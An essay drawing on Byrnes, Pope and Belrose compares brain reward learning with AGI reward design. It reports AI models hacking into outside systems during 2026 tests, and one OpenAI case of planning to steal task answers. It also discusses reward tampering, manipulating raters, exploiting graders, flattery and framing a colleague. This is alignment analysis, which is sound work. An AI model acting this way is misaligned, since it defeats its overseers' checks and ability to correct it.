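If a mutation makes an animal enjoy injury, the animal probably dies young and the species survives. Natural selection could therefore find workable teaching signals through many failures. AGI designers can also run many trials, and much faster, but only as long as a failed trial does no lasting harm.

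In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay *AI is easy to control*. One reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that "unfortunately you die if you get it wrong", so there is no chance to retrain the system.

Evolution also shaped brains very indirectly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals in one generation go through billions of learning steps, and everything they learned is lost when they die. Selection then slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. AI developers can keep what a system has learned and directly choose its rewards.

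Designing a reward should be easier for people than it was for evolution, as long as they can correct their mistakes. It becomes harder once a system is capable enough to stop its designers from correcting it.

### A learner that can reach its teacher

The hypothalamus and brainstem change somewhat during life, though Asterisk describes their capacity for rewiring as tiny compared with the cortex's. No animal can deliberately edit the reward function they implement, though people can get round it with drugs. An AGI's reward function would be software, and a system good at programming and at defeating computer security might be able to change it.

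Engineers could run the reward code on a separate machine that the AGI can't write to, which would protect the code about as well as the skull protects the brainstem. But the AGI could still feed the code false information or manipulate the people who supply the ratings, so the problem is harder than evolution's even with good security.

Recent incidents make this less hypothetical. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. A reader's comment on Byrnes's *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) describes one case at OpenAI in which a message board accidentally served as a memory for the models. By this account, the models began by trying to solve the tasks and ended up with a longer-term plan to hack into OpenAI for the solutions. Stealing the answers, like rewriting a reward, lets a model score well without doing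 the work, though the two are not the same.

### A learner more capable than its teacher

An AGI might come to understand its teacher far better than the teacher could understand the AGI. The usual examples are sweeteners and contraception, where people understood a reward well enough to separate it from the function for which it evolved. Sweetness rewards people for eating sugar, so chemists found substances that taste sweet but supply little or no energy. Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children.

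These parallels are weak. The hardwired circuits still get the taste or touch they detect, and evolution had no mechanism for detecting the trick and responding to it. A person also shares a body with the circuits being fooled, so someone who lived on sweeteners would starve, whereas an AGI that fooled its designers might suffer no harm.

Pope rejects a similar argument about ice cream, according to a reader's summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution couldn't punish them for wanting it, whereas developers can penalise an AI for misbehaving. This is a fair point about misbehaviour that appears in training, but a very capable AGI could create situations that its training never covered, just as people invented ice cream. A large gap in ability therefore makes the problem harder, though we have little evidence from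 nature of how much.

### Copying, inspecting and rerunning

The clearest advantage AGI designers have over neuroscientists is that they can repeat an experiment exactly. A neuroscientist can't give the same mouse its first day of training twice. If Silva's group could have compared each mouse with an identical copy, they could have seen directly that their light-sensitive protein had weakened the circuit.

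Pope and Belrose argue that developers have the advantage of being able to reset an AI's memory and test the effect of each change in many simulated environments, without the AI adapting to the tests (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*).

Byrnes agrees that designers can read and adjust every connection in a language model, which nobody can do even in a mouse. But reading the connections is different from understanding them. If a model answers "apple", he thinks it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, if an aircraft tends to tilt left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly soon. *Quick takes* adds that research explaining these systems is of little use if it comes too late.

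Byrnes also argues that several of these advantages would shrink with a brain-like AGI, because it would never stop learning. Once it had read the morning newspaper, its connections would differ from those the designers had tested. The designers could let copies learn in many different settings and then test each copy. That would recover much of the advantage, but not for experiences they hadn't thought of.

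Controlling what the system sees would also help less. A person can lie in bed and work out something important about string theory with no new information coming in.

Pope and Belrose also expect training to remove secret plots. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts each connection in the direction that improves performance, so it should repurpose the circuits behind a plot for more useful work. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years through millions of other thoughts. He suspects the reason is that temporal-difference learning, which shapes desires in his theory, is much cruder than gradient descent. The example shows that the brain's learning doesn't reliably remove unused desires, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would.

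Copying and inspection make the engineering easier, and they are the best reason to think designers could succeed without the long series of failures evolution went through.

### How language models learn

Byrnes's theory describes a system that learns from rewards throughout its life. A language model does most of its learning before it gets any reward, by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. Developers then train it further, partly with rewards, and usually stop changing its connections before they release it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that if you explain something to such a model in one conversation, it normally doesn't remember it in the next.

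Overriding a released model usually stops it without changing what it has learned, unless the developers later use the record of the override for training. In a brain, the corrective signals keep training the predictors, so a mouse gradually loses a learned blink that is no longer useful.

Byrnes thinks imitation also works differently in brains and language models. When a language model predicts a word, that prediction can become its output. When a person listens to someone speaking, the brain predicts sounds, but those predictions don't make the listener say them. He argues that people imitate others when they want to, whereas a newly trained language model needs no motivation to imitate human text.

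*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, published in July 2026, tries to estimate how much imitative learning and reinforcement learning each contribute. It suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model, even if it took half of all the computing.

In a version of his made-up example, an untrained network has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing a task. Imitation raises that to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10, but those 10 bits turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

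One reader objected that goals and habits of reasoning may take very little information to specify, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change them a lot. Other information, such as which pastry a particular bakery is famous for, has nothing to do with safety. Byrnes called the reader's overall position very reasonable. He had written that if so little reinforcement learning already causes obvious problems, that is a bad sign for models trained with more.

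### Four loss functions

Byrnes's August post sorts the misbehaviour of language models by their loss functions, the measures that training tries to improve:

| What training favours | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
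| Passing automatic checks | Ruthlessly doing whatever passes the check | The 2026 break-ins during tests |
| Approval from another language model | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models that make poor work look successful |

He expects that the more a model gets of each kind of training, the more it will show the matching misbehaviour. Current models get a lot of the last two kinds, so he expects them to learn to predict which grader is scoring them and exploit its weakness.

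The last three rows are consistent with the general lesson that a learner adapts to the teacher it actually has, including the teacher's errors. The first row has no close parallel in Byrnes's account of the brain, because text prediction trains the model to reproduce people's behaviour directly.

Byrnes's post classifies well-known cases rather than reporting an experiment, and he says that language model alignment isn't his main field. A reader pointed out that imitation alone doesn't explain why the Bing chatbot was so much stranger than other models of its time. Results on reward hacking also fit more than one row of the classification. The models that Jose and Stastny rewarded for cheating became more willing to frame a colleague, which looks more like a human vice than a ruthless way to pass a check. The reward seems to have brought out something the models had already learned from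 human writing.

### Why Byrnes expects a different kind of AGI

Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to be brain-like, mainly because he thinks language models can't learn in the open-ended way people do. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he imagines sealing away a large group of geniuses for a century. He expects they would emerge with whole new sciences, and that language models with fixed connections would not.

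In discussion with readers, Byrnes proposes a more specific test. Developers would train a language model only on text that owes nothing to linear algebra, then put a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail at hard problems that went beyond the book. Each concept depends on others, and the model would have to work them all out again, with its connections unchanged, every time it produced a word. A student would also be lost at first, but weeks of study would change her brain until she understood the book.

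Nobody has run this test. One reader argued that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material. Another reader pointed to a method from the company Sakana that quickly turns a document into changes to a model's connections. Byrnes doubts that this is the kind of learning he means. If methods like this improve, though, language models will become more brain-like in one important way, and questions about lifelong training will apply to them too.

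He also points to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself rather than copying people. In 72-hour training runs, it went far beyond what people had learned about these games over centuries. He thinks reinforcement learning has done nothing comparable for language models.

In March he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. In the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he considered a more recent AI result, on the unit distance conjecture. He argued that mathematicians with the right background can follow it quickly using ideas they already know, whereas a student needs years to learn a new field. He added that the developers had apparently not published the models' reasoning for other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, so mathematicians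 were still puzzled about how the models had found the answer.

These results show that language models can answer questions that mathematicians had left open, and a result that is easy to follow may still have been hard to find. They are weaker evidence about learning that builds on itself for decades, because mathematics has a large human literature and answers that can be checked automatically, and Byrnes expects language models to do best under those two conditions.

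Byrnes says that language models will *never* do a certain kind of "figuring things out", but he calls this an opinion he isn't defending and admits he finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. The abilities of language models in late 2026 make it risky to plan only for a brain-like AGI, though they don't refute him. If language models reach AGI first, the evidence from the brain will apply mostly to the later stages of their training, when rewards matter.

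### Two readings of the human case

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, partly based on a comparison with raising children. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Yet most children absorb the values of their culture and become reasonably decent adults. Pope and Belrose argue that developers should be able to do better because they can adjust an AI's connections directly.

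They also stress that the innate drives behind human values are fairly simple. If simple drives and a crude upbringing usually produce good values, instilling them may not be hard, and many different reward functions might work.

Byrnes thinks this mixes up two explanations. Either upbringing shapes children into kind adults, or children have innate drives that make them want to fit in, imitate people they admire and care about others. He leans towards innate drives. To him, crediting parents with making children kind is almost as absurd as crediting them with giving children hearts with four chambers. (He accepts that neglect or lead poisoning can do great damage.)

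He agrees that the drives are simple compared with a large trained model. He guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. A short program can still be hard to find. AlphaZero's reward is only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but swapping the two signs would train it to try to lose.

He thinks ratings from people don't solve this because they capture adults' preferences, not the drives those preferences grew from. An adult's sense of humour, for instance, is very different from the circuit in the hypothalamus that he thinks triggers laughter. He allows that copying adult preferences might work well enough for language models, but that would be a separate argument that couldn't rely on how children develop.

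The evidence on animals favours a mixture of the two explanations. The songs of foster-raised zebra finches depended on both the tutor and an innate sense of rhythm. One of Byrnes's readers adds that some people become sociopaths despite a normal upbringing, which suggests that upbringing isn't enough when the drives are unusual. Neither case shows how precisely designers would have to copy human drives. In Metoyer's small simulated worlds, a penalty for pressing the button worked only if it was large enough, so the details of at least some reward functions matter.

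Well-behaved language models don't settle the question either, because they learned from text by people who already had social drives. They could pick up decent behaviour without anyone working out what those drives are. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes traces much of the disagreement about how hard alignment is to a single drive he calls Approval Reward. He thinks people and today's language models have something like it. Optimists tend to assume that future AIs will have it too, and pessimists that they won't.

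Byrnes adds that even an easy method wouldn't guarantee safety, because some people would not use it. They might want an AI that pursues profit or military victory as hard as it can, or think it unethical to build only obedient machines. This is a major reason he considers 1% far too low, and it would apply to language models as much as to a brain-like AGI.
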